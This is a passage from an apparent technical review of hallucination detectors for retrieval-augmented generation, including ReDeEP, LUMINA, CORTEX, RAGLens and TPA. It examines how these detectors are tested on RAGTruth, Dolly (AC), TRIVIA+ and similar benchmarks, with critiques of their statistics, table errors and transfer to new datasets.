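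The paper's main objection to ReDeEP and similar detectors is that they need extensive tuning for each model and dataset, and so often generalise poorly. It also objects that Sun and colleagues linked their scores to hallucination without checking that the scores measure the use of context and memory. LUMINA's own scores passed four checks on four models:

- The context score was higher with documents than without them.
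- It was higher for summaries than for question answering.
- The memory score was higher without documents than with them.
- It was higher for data-to-text writing than for summaries.

These checks are useful because they could have failed, but they don't rule out other explanations. A prediction might settle late because the task is hard, whether or not the model is using memory. Answering without documents is harder, and data-to-text writing produced far more errors than summarisation, so a measure of difficulty would probably pass the last two checks too. The very large test statistics (up to 109) come partly from treating more than 65,000 tokens as independent observations, although tokens from the same answer are closely related.

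*CORTEX*, published in June 2026, runs the finished answer through an open model twice, once with the documents and once without. For each token, it subtracts one run's last-layer vector from the other's. The difference shows how much the documents changed the model's processing of that token.

A faithful word can show little change if the answer has already stated the relevant fact. After "The bridge opened in 1931 and was rebuilt in 1968", the model can work out "37 years later" from the answer itself. CORTEX therefore calculates how much the documents changed the earlier answer tokens, weighted by attention, and subtracts that from the change in the current token. A classifier trained on labelled tokens receives both the original change and the adjusted one. Adding the adjusted change reduced false alarms on words that depended on the documents indirectly.

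CORTEX then smooths the scores, because human annotators usually mark several words in a row. It assumes a 99.3% chance that a token has the same label as its neighbour, which on its own implies runs of about 140 tokens. The smoothing improved the results on RAGTruth, but it can make CORTEX miss very short errors. By the paper's formula, a single token with a raw score of 0.99, surrounded by tokens with scores of 0.01, would end up at about 0.005, while four such tokens in a row would keep almost their full scores.

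### Features that fire on unsupported details

The detectors above use either quantities researchers defined in advance or whole vectors that are hard to interpret. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) look for more specific signals. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a very long list. The one they used for Llama 2 7B has about 131,000 features, of which at most 192 are active on any token. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise.

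Their detector, RAGLens, works in four steps:

1. Run the prompt and answer through the model and calculate the features at one layer.
2. Keep each feature's highest value anywhere in the answer.
3. Select the 1,000 features that reveal the most about the hallucination labels in the training data.
4. Learn a separate curve for each feature, which converts its value into evidence for or against a hallucination, and add up the results.

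Because the last step is a sum, a user can see which features led to a warning and which words activated them. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" when the context gives no age. GPT-5 wrote the feature descriptions after reading 24 examples for each feature. It then used its description of the number feature to predict that feature's activation on 24 new examples, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the real values.

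The features improve interpretability more than accuracy. When Xiong and colleagues used the model's raw vectors instead, the detector did about as well with many dimensions, but its performance fell faster as they reduced the number of dimensions. They also found that middle layers worked best for summaries and question answering, whereas ReDeEP's memory signal came from later layers.

The researchers tested whether a feature responds to the context by editing the context and keeping the answer unchanged. In one example, an article reports that a medal will be available again from "January 1", and a model's summary gives the date as "January 1, 2021". A feature for ungrounded numbers was strongly active on the year. Its activation dropped when the researchers added "2021" to the article but stayed high when they added "2023" instead. This is good evidence that the feature depends on the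 relation between the article and the summary.

In a question-answering example, however, removing the context entirely also lowered the activation. A number without any context is unsupported, so the feature seems to depend on having a text to compare the number with. These cases are hand-picked, and nobody knows how many of the 1,000 features behave this way.

The most informative experiment changed the value of the feature for unsupported numbers and times while the model was writing. This feature tends to become active just before an invented number. With the feature at zero or below, the model still continued "at the age of" with an invented 30 or 25, but with the feature set to a high value, it wrote "an unspecified age". Xiong and colleagues suggest that the feature reflects the model's awareness that a detail may be unsupported. A signal that predicts hallucinations can therefore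 also help prevent them, which a correlation with the labels could not have shown.

Another feature, for wrong opening hours in Llama 2 13B, usually becomes active only when the model is already writing the error, so it can help detect the error but not prevent it. The researchers therefore mainly correct answers afterwards, by showing the model the suspicious words and asking it to revise the answer.

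### Weights, memory and a different reader

All of these methods need a model's weights, which developers of closed models such as GPT-6 Sol do not release. RAGLens also needs a sparse autoencoder for that model. Xiong and colleagues used public autoencoders where they could but trained their own for Llama 2 13B and two Qwen3 models.

Storing all the attention weights for a long text can take a lot of memory, because every head has a weight for every pair of tokens. Llama 2 7B's attention weights take about 2 gigabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens (1,024 heads × 1,000² pairs × 2 bytes) and 33 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens. A model with the same number of heads would need about 20 terabytes for 100,000 tokens.

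A program can avoid most of this by processing the text in smaller steps, but it then runs more slowly. Lu and colleagues had a graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, so they processed each answer one token at a time, which took about 20 seconds per answer. GPT-6 Sol took 2 seconds to judge a RAGTruth answer. LUMINA and CORTEX each have to process the answer twice, the second time with different documents or none.

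The usual way to check answers from a closed model is to run the finished text through an open one. CORTEX was built for this, and RAGLens and LUMINA can also work this way. In some of LUMINA's tests, a different model was as good at detecting hallucinations as the model that wrote the answer.

That result is convenient, but it changes what the signals mean. Suppose GPT-6 Sol recalls from training that the bridge carries 4,000 cars a day, and Llama 2 7B then processes the answer. Llama's feed-forward layers hold what Llama learned in training, which may not include the figure. A high memory score therefore shows only that Llama did not easily predict the figure from the context, not that GPT-6 Sol relied on memory. Used this way, the detector is another checker that compares an answer with a text, like the classifier on Mistral 7B's activations in RefChecker's comparison.

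## Combining two benchmarks in one study

A good score on one dataset may depend on the kind of text in it or on the habits of its annotators, so researchers often test a detector on two. For detectors that use a model's internal signals, a common pair is RAGTruth and Dolly (AC), a set of 100 difficult prompts from databricks-dolly-15k. The papers that introduced ReDeEP, TPA and RAGLens all report scores on both, but some figures in their tables are wrong.

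### How the two datasets became a pair

Sun and colleagues posted *ReDeEP* in October 2024 and revised it in January 2025. Their detector needs the weights of the model that wrote the answer, and RAGTruth already had human labels for answers from two open models, Llama 2 7B and 13B. The team collected its own labels for the Dolly answers. In May 2025, Wang's *SEReDeEP* proposed extending the method with semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's possible answers differ in meaning.

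Lu and colleagues, who introduced TPA in December 2025, treat the two datasets as one public benchmark established by Sun and colleagues, and say they use it for a fair comparison. Xiong and colleagues, who developed RAGLens, point out that both datasets have human labels for answers by the two Llama 2 models. Convenience is probably a large part of the appeal, since anyone with a new detector can reuse the prompts, the labels and the published scores of more than a dozen competing methods.

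| | RAGTruth | Dolly (AC) |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers per model | 450 | 99 or 100 |
| Separate training answers | yes, for Llama 2 | no |
| Tasks | question answering, data-to-text writing, news summaries | closed question answering, information extraction, summarisation |
| Source of answers | six models from 2023, plus Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B |
| Labels | marked spans, reduced to yes or no | yes or no for the whole answer |
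| Choice of prompts | by source and topic | the hardest of 1,000, as judged by Falcon |
| Hallucinated, Llama 2 7B | 226 of 450 (50%) | 57 of 99 (58%) |
| Hallucinated, Llama 2 13B | 207 of 450 (46%) | 54 of 99 (55%) |

Xiong and colleagues say the Dolly contexts were verified as relevant and accurate, but the RefChecker team, which chose the prompts, reports no such check. The same three people labelled Llama 3 8B's answers in both datasets, so any habits they had would affect both sets of scores.

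*ReDeEP* doesn't report the counts in the last two rows, but they follow from its scores. On Llama 2 7B's Dolly answers, the chunk version's recall, accuracy and F1 all fit a set of 99 answers in which it caught 47 of 57 hallucinations and raised 16 false alarms. The figures for methods that use an LLM judge fit 58 hallucinations in 100 answers, so the test of ReDeEP's own method seems to be missing one answer. The published version of the paper adds that the team could filter out answers on which the annotators disagreed. Since 99 or 100 answers remain from 100 prompts, the team can have removed hardly any.

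### The scores side by side

These are the AUCs that the three papers report for their own detectors. ReDeEP's are for the chunk version.

| Detector | RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | Dolly (AC), Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | Dolly (AC), Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.746 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.842 |
| TPA | 0.787 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.816 |
| RAGLens | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.857 |

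RAGLens leads throughout. TPA beats ReDeEP on RAGTruth but not on Dolly, though an error in Lu and colleagues' own table obscures the Dolly result. The "AUC" column for Dolly gives ReDeEP 0.514 for Llama 2 7B instead of 0.795. The 0.514 is the Pearson correlation between ReDeEP's scores and the labels, which *ReDeEP* reports in the column beside the AUC. The other results taken from that paper have the same mistake, including an "AUC" of −0.0089 for one method, although an AUC cannot be negative.

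Because of this error, Lu and colleagues conclude that TPA ranks first on Dolly for Llama 2 13B by a statistically significant margin. TPA's AUC is lower than ReDeEP's there, although its F1 is higher (0.808 against 0.760). For Llama 3 8B, TPA has the higher AUC on Dolly (0.761 against 0.735).

A program that flags every answer gets an F1 of 0.73 on this dataset, because 57 of the 99 answers from Llama 2 7B are hallucinated. None of the competing methods in Sun and colleagues' table reaches that figure, and neither does the token version of ReDeEP. AUC is a better measure than F1 here because such a program gets only 0.5.

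The labelled answers in both benchmarks also come from old models. Dolly (AC) covers three Llama models from 2023 and 2024, so Lu and colleagues could test TPA on Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B only with RAGTruth's prompts. For Qwen3 8B, a model from 2025, they collected new answers and had Claude Opus 4.6 label them. TPA's AUC was 0.824, against 0.792 for the best competitor. Claude's labels matched the human ones on 82% of Llama 2 7B's answers, though some mismatches may come from errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed.

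### One method, fitted twice

None of these results shows that a detector fitted to one kind of text also works on another, because each team fitted its detector separately to each dataset. Sun and colleagues chose different attention heads, feed-forward layers and weights for the two datasets, as well as different cut-offs for flagging an answer. For Llama 2 13B, the chunk version's cut-off was 0.6 on RAGTruth and 0.2 on Dolly. The results do show that the same procedure can produce a useful detector on both datasets if labelled answers from each are available.

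Dolly has no training answers, so both teams divided up the test set. Xiong and colleagues split it in half, fitted RAGLens on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. Each fit therefore selected 1,000 features from about 131,000 using roughly 50 labelled answers. Lu and colleagues trained TPA on 99 answers and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 100. Both designs keep the tested answers out of the training data, but TPA had about twice as many training answers.

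Sun and colleagues report selecting the settings by twofold validation. That should give one set of settings for each half, but the paper lists only one per model. If they picked the settings that did best over both halves and then reported the score on the same answers, the score is somewhat too high. The published version describes a search over 1 to 32 heads, 1 to 32 layers and about 20 weights, and with so many combinations and so few answers, some will do well by luck.

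The comparison with competing methods is uneven too. One competitor is a Llama 2 13B model that the team trained on RAGTruth to detect hallucinations. This detector had not been trained on Dolly, while ReDeEP's settings had been adjusted to it. The detector's accuracy on Llama 2 13B's answers was 70% on RAGTruth and 55% on Dolly. A fairer comparison would also choose ReDeEP's settings on RAGTruth before testing it on Dolly.

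A second dataset can still show when a result depends on the data. Sun and colleagues tested each of ReDeEP's two scores alone, using the chunk version. With both Llama 2 models, the context score was more useful on both datasets. With Llama 3 8B, the context score was better on RAGTruth (an AUC of 0.692, against 0.608 for the memory score), but the memory score was better on Dolly (0.733 against 0.617). The reversal could be noise, since each Dolly figure has a margin of error of about 0.1, but it is still a reason not to assume that hallucinations show up in the same way in every model and kind of text.

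### Copied results and copied mistakes

Both later papers take most of their scores for competing methods from *ReDeEP*. This saves work and avoids the suspicion that a team ran those methods badly, but it also carries any mistakes in the original table into the later papers.

In that table, SelfCheckGPT, Perplexity, LN-Entropy and Energy each have the same figures for Llama 2 7B as for Llama 2 13B. The duplicates remain in the version published at the ICLR 2025 conference, and Xiong and colleagues repeat them.

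The rows cannot be right for both models. SelfCheckGPT's recall on RAGTruth is 0.3584, which is 81 of the 226 hallucinated answers from Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 13B has 207 hallucinated answers, and no whole number divided by 207 rounds to 0.3584. The recall figures on Dolly lead to the same conclusion for all four methods. Evidently the team reused the 7B results for the 13B model. These methods rarely scored near the top, so correcting the rows would probably not change which detector scored highest.

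A more misleading mistake is that the table prints precision in the recall column for some methods. One is ITI, a classifier that reads the activations of attention heads. On Llama 2 7B's RAGTruth answers, its accuracy is 0.5667 and its F1 is 0.6745. With 226 hallucinated answers out of 450, those scores mean that ITI caught 202 of the hallucinated answers and raised 171 false alarms. Its recall is therefore 202/226, or 0.894, and its precision is 202/373, or 0.5416, but the table gives 0.5416 as the recall. The same calculation reveals this mistake for at least four other methods on this dataset.

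Lu and colleagues copy ITI's 0.5416 into their recall column, where TPA has 0.833. ITI actually caught more hallucinations than TPA did, though it also raised many false alarms. The copied figure makes ITI appear to miss nearly half of the hallucinations.

The published version of *ReDeEP* fixes one weakness in the test of AARF, the method for reducing hallucinations. The prompt for GPT-4o now labels the two answers A and B, although AARF's answer still comes first.

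### How large a gap has to be

If Sun and colleagues had drawn another 99 prompts from the same source, ReDeEP's AUC would have come out a little differently. The standard error estimates the typical size of such differences. For an AUC of A, with m hallucinated and n sound answers, a common approximation is

**SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)**

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Q₁ estimates the chance that two random hallucinated answers both score higher than one sound answer, and Q₂ the chance that one hallucinated answer scores higher than two sound ones.

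For ReDeEP on Llama 2 7B's Dolly answers, A is 0.795, m is 57 and n is 42, which gives a standard error of 0.044. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.71 to 0.88. On RAGTruth, with 226 hallucinated and 224 sound answers, the AUC of 0.746 has a standard error of 0.023 and an interval from 0.70 to 0.79. The intervals overlap considerably, so there is little evidence that ReDeEP works better on Dolly than on RAGTruth.

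To judge whether ReDeEP is better than its closest competitor, we need the standard error of the difference between their AUCs. The last two columns of this table give it under two assumptions about how strongly the two AUCs are correlated across samples of answers.

| Test | ReDeEP | Best competitor | Gap | Standard error, no correlation | Standard error, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
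| RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 0.746 | 0.729 (RAGAS) | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Dolly (AC), Llama 2 7B | 0.795 | 0.711 (TruLens) | 0.084 | 0.067 | 0.048 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 0.824 | 0.809 (SEP) | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| Dolly (AC), Llama 2 13B | 0.842 | 0.721 (EigenScore) | 0.121 | 0.064 | 0.046 |

TruLens has GPT-4o-mini rate the overlap between answer and context, while SEP and EigenScore read the answering model's internal states. On RAGTruth, the AUC gaps between ReDeEP and the best competitor are smaller than their standard errors whether or not the AUCs are assumed to be correlated, so the two methods are effectively tied. The gaps on Dolly are larger but less certain. Only the gap for Llama 2 13B exceeds two standard errors, and only if the AUCs are correlated. ReDeEP's tuning on Dolly may also have widened both Dolly gaps.

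The detectors' scores are likely to be somewhat correlated because both judge the same answers. If a sample contains many obvious hallucinations, both detectors do well on it, and this shared effect cancels out in the difference between their scores. A paired test uses each detector's result on every answer, which lets us measure the correlation instead of assuming it.

Nobody can run a paired test on accuracy scores copied from a table, because the result depends on which answers each detector got right. ReDeEP classified 73 of the 99 Dolly answers from Llama 2 7B correctly. Suppose another detector got 68 of the same 99 right. If the two disagreed on only five answers and ReDeEP was right on all five, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 6% of the time. If they disagreed on 25 and ReDeEP was right on 15, the figure would be 42%. The published totals would be the same in both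 cases. Publishing every detector's score for every answer would make paired tests possible, and would also have exposed the mistakes in the copied figures.

RAGLens's lead over ReDeEP on RAGTruth is convincing even without a paired test. The gap is 0.095 for Llama 2 7B and 0.072 for Llama 2 13B, about three standard errors each. On Dolly with Llama 2 13B, the gap of 0.015 could easily be due to chance.

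Lu and colleagues do report significance tests, but these account only for variation between training runs. They trained TPA with five random seeds and compared the results with the strongest competitor. For Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.0007 between seeds, and the p-value was below 0.001, so retraining TPA would be unlikely to change the ranking. But all five runs used the same 450 answers, and the standard error from the choice of answers is about 0.021, some thirty times the standard deviation between seeds.

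### Four ways to combine datasets

The three papers report their results for the two datasets side by side, which can show whether a ranking of detectors holds on different material. The ranking did not hold for Perplexity, which flags answers to which the model assigned a low probability. Its AUC for Llama 2 7B was 0.509 on RAGTruth, about the same as guessing, and 0.683 on Dolly. But two datasets are too few to make consistent wins convincing, because if two detectors were equally good, one or the other would still win on both datasets half the time.

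A researcher can also average the scores, which gives a single ranking but hides disagreements like the one between TPA and ReDeEP. For Llama 2 7B, ReDeEP's average is 0.770 and TPA's is 0.750, so ReDeEP's lead on 99 Dolly answers outweighs TPA's lead on 450 RAGTruth answers. The average is also slightly less precise than the RAGTruth score alone, because the smaller Dolly set gets half the weight. ReDeEP's average has a standard error of 0.025.

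Averages are more useful with more datasets. The main result on LLM-AggreFact, the ten-dataset collection used to test MiniCheck, is the average balanced accuracy over all ten. Winning on nine of ten datasets is much stronger evidence for a checker than winning on two of two, because two equally good checkers would split ten datasets at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time. This assumes that the datasets are independent, which may not be true if they share source texts or annotators.

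Pooling means putting all the answers into one set and computing a single score. In this invented example, a detector can tell two datasets apart but cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

| | Answers | Hallucinated | Score for every answer | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 100 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Second dataset | 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 200 | 100 | – | 0.80 |

The pooled AUC is high only because the first dataset has more hallucinations. Pooling can also make a good detector look worse. Even if its scores separate the answers perfectly within each dataset, its pooled AUC can fall below 1 when the scores run higher on one dataset than on the other. If we pooled Llama 2 7B's answers from RAGTruth and Dolly, 30% of the pairs used to compute the AUC would contain one answer from each dataset, and only 3% would contain two Dolly answers.

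RAGTruth itself pools three tasks, and Llama 2 7B hallucinated far more often in data-to-text writing than in the other two. A detector that ranked answers only by their task's hallucination rate would have an AUC of about 0.69 on the whole corpus. The figure may differ on the test portion, where the rates are lower, but it is close enough to ReDeEP's 0.746 that ReDeEP's score may partly reflect differences between tasks. Pooling might also explain Perplexity's poor result, if data-to-text answers are easy for the model to predict yet often wrong. Separate AUCs for the three tasks would settle both questions.

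The fourth way is to train on one dataset and test on the other. It is the only one of the four designs that tests transfer directly. RAGTruth and Dolly would suit it well, because Dolly lacks training data but would be needed only for testing. A team could fit its detector on RAGTruth's training answers, fix every setting including the cut-off, and test once on all the Dolly answers. The margin of error would still be wide, but a large drop in performance would be visible. Xiong and colleagues ran tests of this kind between RAGTruth and two other datasets, but did not include Dolly.

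### Other pairings

Xiong and colleagues added those two datasets, AggreFact and TofuEval, to see whether RAGLens works with other model architectures, including newer Llama models and two Qwen3 models. From TofuEval, they used the topic-focused summaries of meetings. The long transcripts with several speakers broaden the range of texts because they are quite unlike RAGTruth's news articles.

The reason they give for using the two is that both contain hallucinations by a variety of language models. This fits TofuEval better than AggreFact. The portion of AggreFact they used has summaries by T5, BART and PEGASUS, which are older and much smaller than the models whose answers researchers now want to check. (AggreFact is also a different collection from LLM-AggreFact.)

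*LUMINA* and *CORTEX* both use RAGTruth and HalluRAG. HalluRAG's facts were too recent for Llama 2 to have learned, which helps separate its use of the context from its use of memory. RAGTruth does not control for memory. But if a detector does worse on HalluRAG, the cause could be either the new facts or the change from human labels to GPT-4o's.

*LRP4RAG* and the 2026 study by Hu, Li and colleagues also report results on RAGTruth and "Dolly", but their Dolly labels don't measure whether the context supports the answer. Their scores therefore don't belong in the same column as those of ReDeEP, TPA and RAGLens.

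HaluEval contributes planted errors, and its summaries were among the test sets for LIM-RA. Pairing it with RAGTruth could show whether a detector that finds planted errors also finds natural ones, if the researcher first removes the length difference between HaluEval's sound and planted answers. RAGBench makes it easy to add subjects such as medicine or car manuals, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification* uses two of its components. Since GPT-4 labelled all the components, agreement between two of them is only weak evidence that the labels are right.

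## Whether detectors hold up on other data

Fairly few studies so far fit a detector on one dataset and test it unchanged on another. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that ranges from summaries to code, notes that many studies use only a narrow set of tasks, typically factual questions or mathematics.

A detector's score can fall on new data even if the detector works as well as before. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) treat a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together, because the labels and the metric can change between benchmarks along with the text. In one experiment, they scored one annotator's marked spans as if they were a detector's output, using the other annotators' marks as the answer key. The F1 for exact matches was 0.288 when the key contained the characters most of the others had marked, and 0.071 when it contained every character any of them had marked.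 The predictions were the same in both cases, but a metric that only requires the predicted span to lie inside a marked one rose from 0.410 to 0.750.

### Recognising the task instead of the error

Published scores for ReDeEP on RAGTruth pool three tasks with very different hallucination rates. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (September 2025), Dubanowska and colleagues at Samsung measured how much this could matter by comparing ReDeEP with a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and passes all others. These are the counts for Llama 2 7B's answers in the test set.

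| Task | Hallucinated | Sound | The rule's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text writing | 123 | 27 | flag |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 | pass |
| News summaries | 51 | 99 | pass |
| All | 226 | 224 | – |

If we pair each hallucinated answer with each non-hallucinated one, the rule ranks 48% of the pairs correctly and 5% wrongly. The other 47% are ties, which count as half correct, so the AUC is 0.71. The rule doesn't use the text of the answers, and its AUC is 0.5 within any single task.

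The chunk version of ReDeEP scored 0.746 on the same answers. For Llama 2 13B, it scored 0.824 and the rule scored 0.809. The pooled figure doesn't show how much the scores vary by task. These are the token version's AUCs for each task.

| Model | Data-to-text | Question answering | News summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
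| Llama 3 8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

With 150 answers per task, the standard errors for Llama 2 7B are about 0.05 to 0.06, so only the question-answering score is clearly better than guessing. ReDeEP has some ability to detect unsupported answers, but much less than the pooled score suggests.

Dubanowska and colleagues suspect that detectors respond to the structured records in the data-to-text prompts. A simple classifier could recognise those prompts perfectly from Llama 2 7B's activations. This shows that the activations contain enough information to distinguish the prompts, but it doesn't show that ReDeEP uses that information, so the separate scores are better evidence.

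### From RAGTruth to SQuAD and Dolly

The same team tested whether ReDeEP's settings carry over between RAGTruth and Dolly (AC), using Llama 3 8B. On Dolly, the AUC was 0.622 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, using Dolly's settings lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.754 to 0.723. The size of the fall on Dolly is uncertain because the dataset has only about 100 answers, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.12.

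They also trained classifiers on Llama 2 7B's internal activations and tested them on answers to SQuAD questions. SAPLMA is an earlier detector of this type.

| Detector | RAGTruth, fitted there | SQuAD, fitted on RAGTruth | SQuAD, fitted there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.514 | 0.686 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 | 0.658 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.485 | 0.668 |
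| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 | – |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 | 0.516 |

The first three detectors learned something useful from training on SQuAD, but training on RAGTruth did not help them on SQuAD. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth went no better, with AUCs of 0.45 to 0.50. ReDeEP, by contrast, did not work even in the ordinary SQuAD test.

The labelling method changed along with the texts. RAGTruth's annotators compared answers with the context, while a Llama 3 70B judge labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. Even a classifier that had learned to detect unsupported claims would have lost some accuracy because of this change, though probably not all of it.

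Xiong and colleagues got much better results with RAGLens, using datasets whose labels all show whether an answer agrees with its source. These AUCs are for the version that uses Llama 2 7B to read the answers.

| Trained on | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| AggreFact | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| TofuEval | 0.775 | 0.616 | 0.785 |

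The detector trained on RAGTruth lost only two or three points compared with detectors trained on the target data, so the claim that detectors based on internal signals do no better than chance on new data is too broad. Xiong and colleagues attribute the small loss to the variety of RAGTruth's tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detector trained on TofuEval, which has a single task, still reached 0.775 on RAGTruth. However, differences between RAGTruth's tasks may have raised that score.

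Detectors transferred unevenly between the tasks in RAGTruth. A detector trained on news summaries scored 0.825 on question answering, compared with 0.884 for one trained on question answering. A detector trained on data-to-text writing scored only 0.539 on summaries.

### Planted errors are easier to find

Chen and colleagues tested several detectors on HaluEval, whose errors ChatGPT was asked to write, and on two sets of natural errors (the question-answering part of RAGTruth and their own benchmark, TRIVIA+). The scores are F1 multiplied by 100.

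| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on each dataset | 99.6 | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 82.5 | 61.7 | 69.4 |
| The same judge with three examples | 82.8 | 62.8 | 69.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 34.6 | 67.5 |

Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, which makes a high F1 easier to reach and explains some of the gap. But the fine-tuned model's AUC, which doesn't depend on that share, also falls from 0.999 on HaluEval to 0.871 on RAGTruth and 0.777 on TRIVIA+. Each version of the model was trained and tested on the same dataset, so these drops reflect how difficult the datasets are rather than how well a detector transfers between them.

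Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, found a similar gap. In their method, a small open model reads the document, question and finished answer. A classifier then combines 18 kinds of signal, most taken from inside the small model. They trained the classifier on a mixture of five datasets that included HaluEval and RAGTruth. Across the seven small models they tried, the AUC was 0.997 or higher on HaluEval and at best 0.81 to 0.84 on RAGTruth.

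Answer length probably explains much of the HaluEval score, since the planted answers are much longer than the sound ones and one of the signals is the ratio of answer length to source length. Singh and colleagues checked that this ratio did not depend on the label, but allowed a difference of up to 0.15 between labels. The difference in HaluEval is about that large (52 extra characters, with contexts that average 344).

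The RAGTruth score is also hard to interpret. Based on the published hallucination rates, a detector given only the task and which of the six models wrote the answer would have an AUC of about 0.84 on the whole corpus. Singh and colleagues' readers are not given this information, but they might get some of it from the prompt's format and the answer's style. The separate AUCs that the paper reports for the six models don't resolve this, because the processed data did not record which model wrote each answer and the groups are therefore artificial.

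Their test set may also be too close to their training set. The 15,090 RAGTruth answers they used match the corpus's training part, which has six answers to each of 2,515 prompts. They describe a stratified split, which balances the classes but does not by itself keep the six answers to a prompt together, so answers to the same prompt may be in both sets.

Singh and colleagues' main test of transfer was LLM-AggreFact, which they kept out of training. Balanced accuracy there was 67% to 70%, compared with 75% for MiniCheck. Depending on the reader, six to nine signals reversed their relation to hallucination, including the strength of the feed-forward layers' output, which the study treats as a sign of memory use. Singh and colleagues attribute these results to document length, because they had cut training documents to 1,200 characters and LLM-AggreFact's average about 3,000. They expect training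 on longer texts to close most of the gap, but have not yet shown that it does.

Training on planted errors can still be useful. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a Qwen3 32B detector trained only on errors planted in peer reviews caught all 20 genuine errors in a sample of 1,161 real reviews. It also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 250 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags were correct.

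Current models show the same gap on image captions. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview located planted errors with an F1 of 0.64 and real ones with an F1 of 0.10, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 on planted errors and 0.07 on real ones. Gemini was ahead on both, which fits the paper's suggestion that planted errors can be used to rank models even though they exaggerate how well the models do.

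### TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ to meet seven criteria:

- The errors are natural.
- People have checked the test labels.
- The contexts are long.
- The training labels include realistic mistakes.
- The errors include both contradicted and unmentioned claims.
- Several models wrote the answers.
- The texts come from several subject areas.

The paper introducing TRIVIA+ reports that none of 23 earlier benchmarks met all seven of its criteria. The criteria naturally suit TRIVIA+, since they were designed together. TRIVIA+ contains only question answering, so it would not have met a criterion requiring several tasks.

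The questions and contexts come from five existing datasets, including MS MARCO, NaturalQuestions and DROP. The researchers first gave the questions to a commercial model from 2024, which they could not name for legal reasons. They kept the questions where its answer shared few words with the reference answer, then gave those questions to Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The resulting dataset has 3,224 answers, of which 35% are unfaithful. The median context has 2,800 characters and the longest has 94,000. The longest context in RAGTruth's question-answering part has 2,800.

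Eighteen trained annotators labelled the answers sentence by sentence. In the first round, two people judged each answer, and Chen and colleagues added a second pair, and then a third, if there was no clear majority. They then removed the least reliable annotators and had three people judge each remaining answer. The strict rule determined each answer's label. Chance-corrected agreement between the annotators was moderate, at 0.46.

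The plain Claude judge had the highest F1 on TRIVIA+, by a small margin. The comparison favoured SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned Mistral model, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for both using the test answers. Adding examples to the judge's prompt or optimising the prompt automatically did not help. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, so a current model would presumably score higher.

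Chen and colleagues also report that all detectors get much worse on long contexts, but the judge's drop could be entirely due to unfaithful answers being rarer there. Its F1 was 0.71 for contexts under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000. Unfaithful answers made up 40% of the short-context answers and 28% of the long-context ones, and F1 tends to fall when they are rarer. Even if the judge had missed unfaithful answers and raised false alarms at the same rates, its F1 would have fallen by about 0.09. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50, more than this effect can explain, so long contexts probably hurt it.

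ReDeEP's AUC was only about 0.60 on TRIVIA+. Between 14% and 22% of the test answers needed more memory than a 95-gigabyte graphics processor had and received a neutral score. TRIVIA+ also has a version of the task problem. Half of its DROP answers are unfaithful, compared with only 18% of its MS MARCO answers, so a detector that recognised only the source dataset would have an AUC of about 0.66, higher than ReDeEP's.

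### What wrong labels do to the scores

TRIVIA+ comes with four extra sets of labels that contain mistakes. One is the output of an LLM judge, two imitate human error by using the votes of annotators who disagreed with the majority, and one has labels flipped at random. The table shows F1 for the same predictions scored against different test labels.

| Test labels | Claude judge with three examples | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
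|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| LLM judge | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| One annotator's dissenting votes | 0.682 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting votes chosen at random | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.613 | 0.620 |

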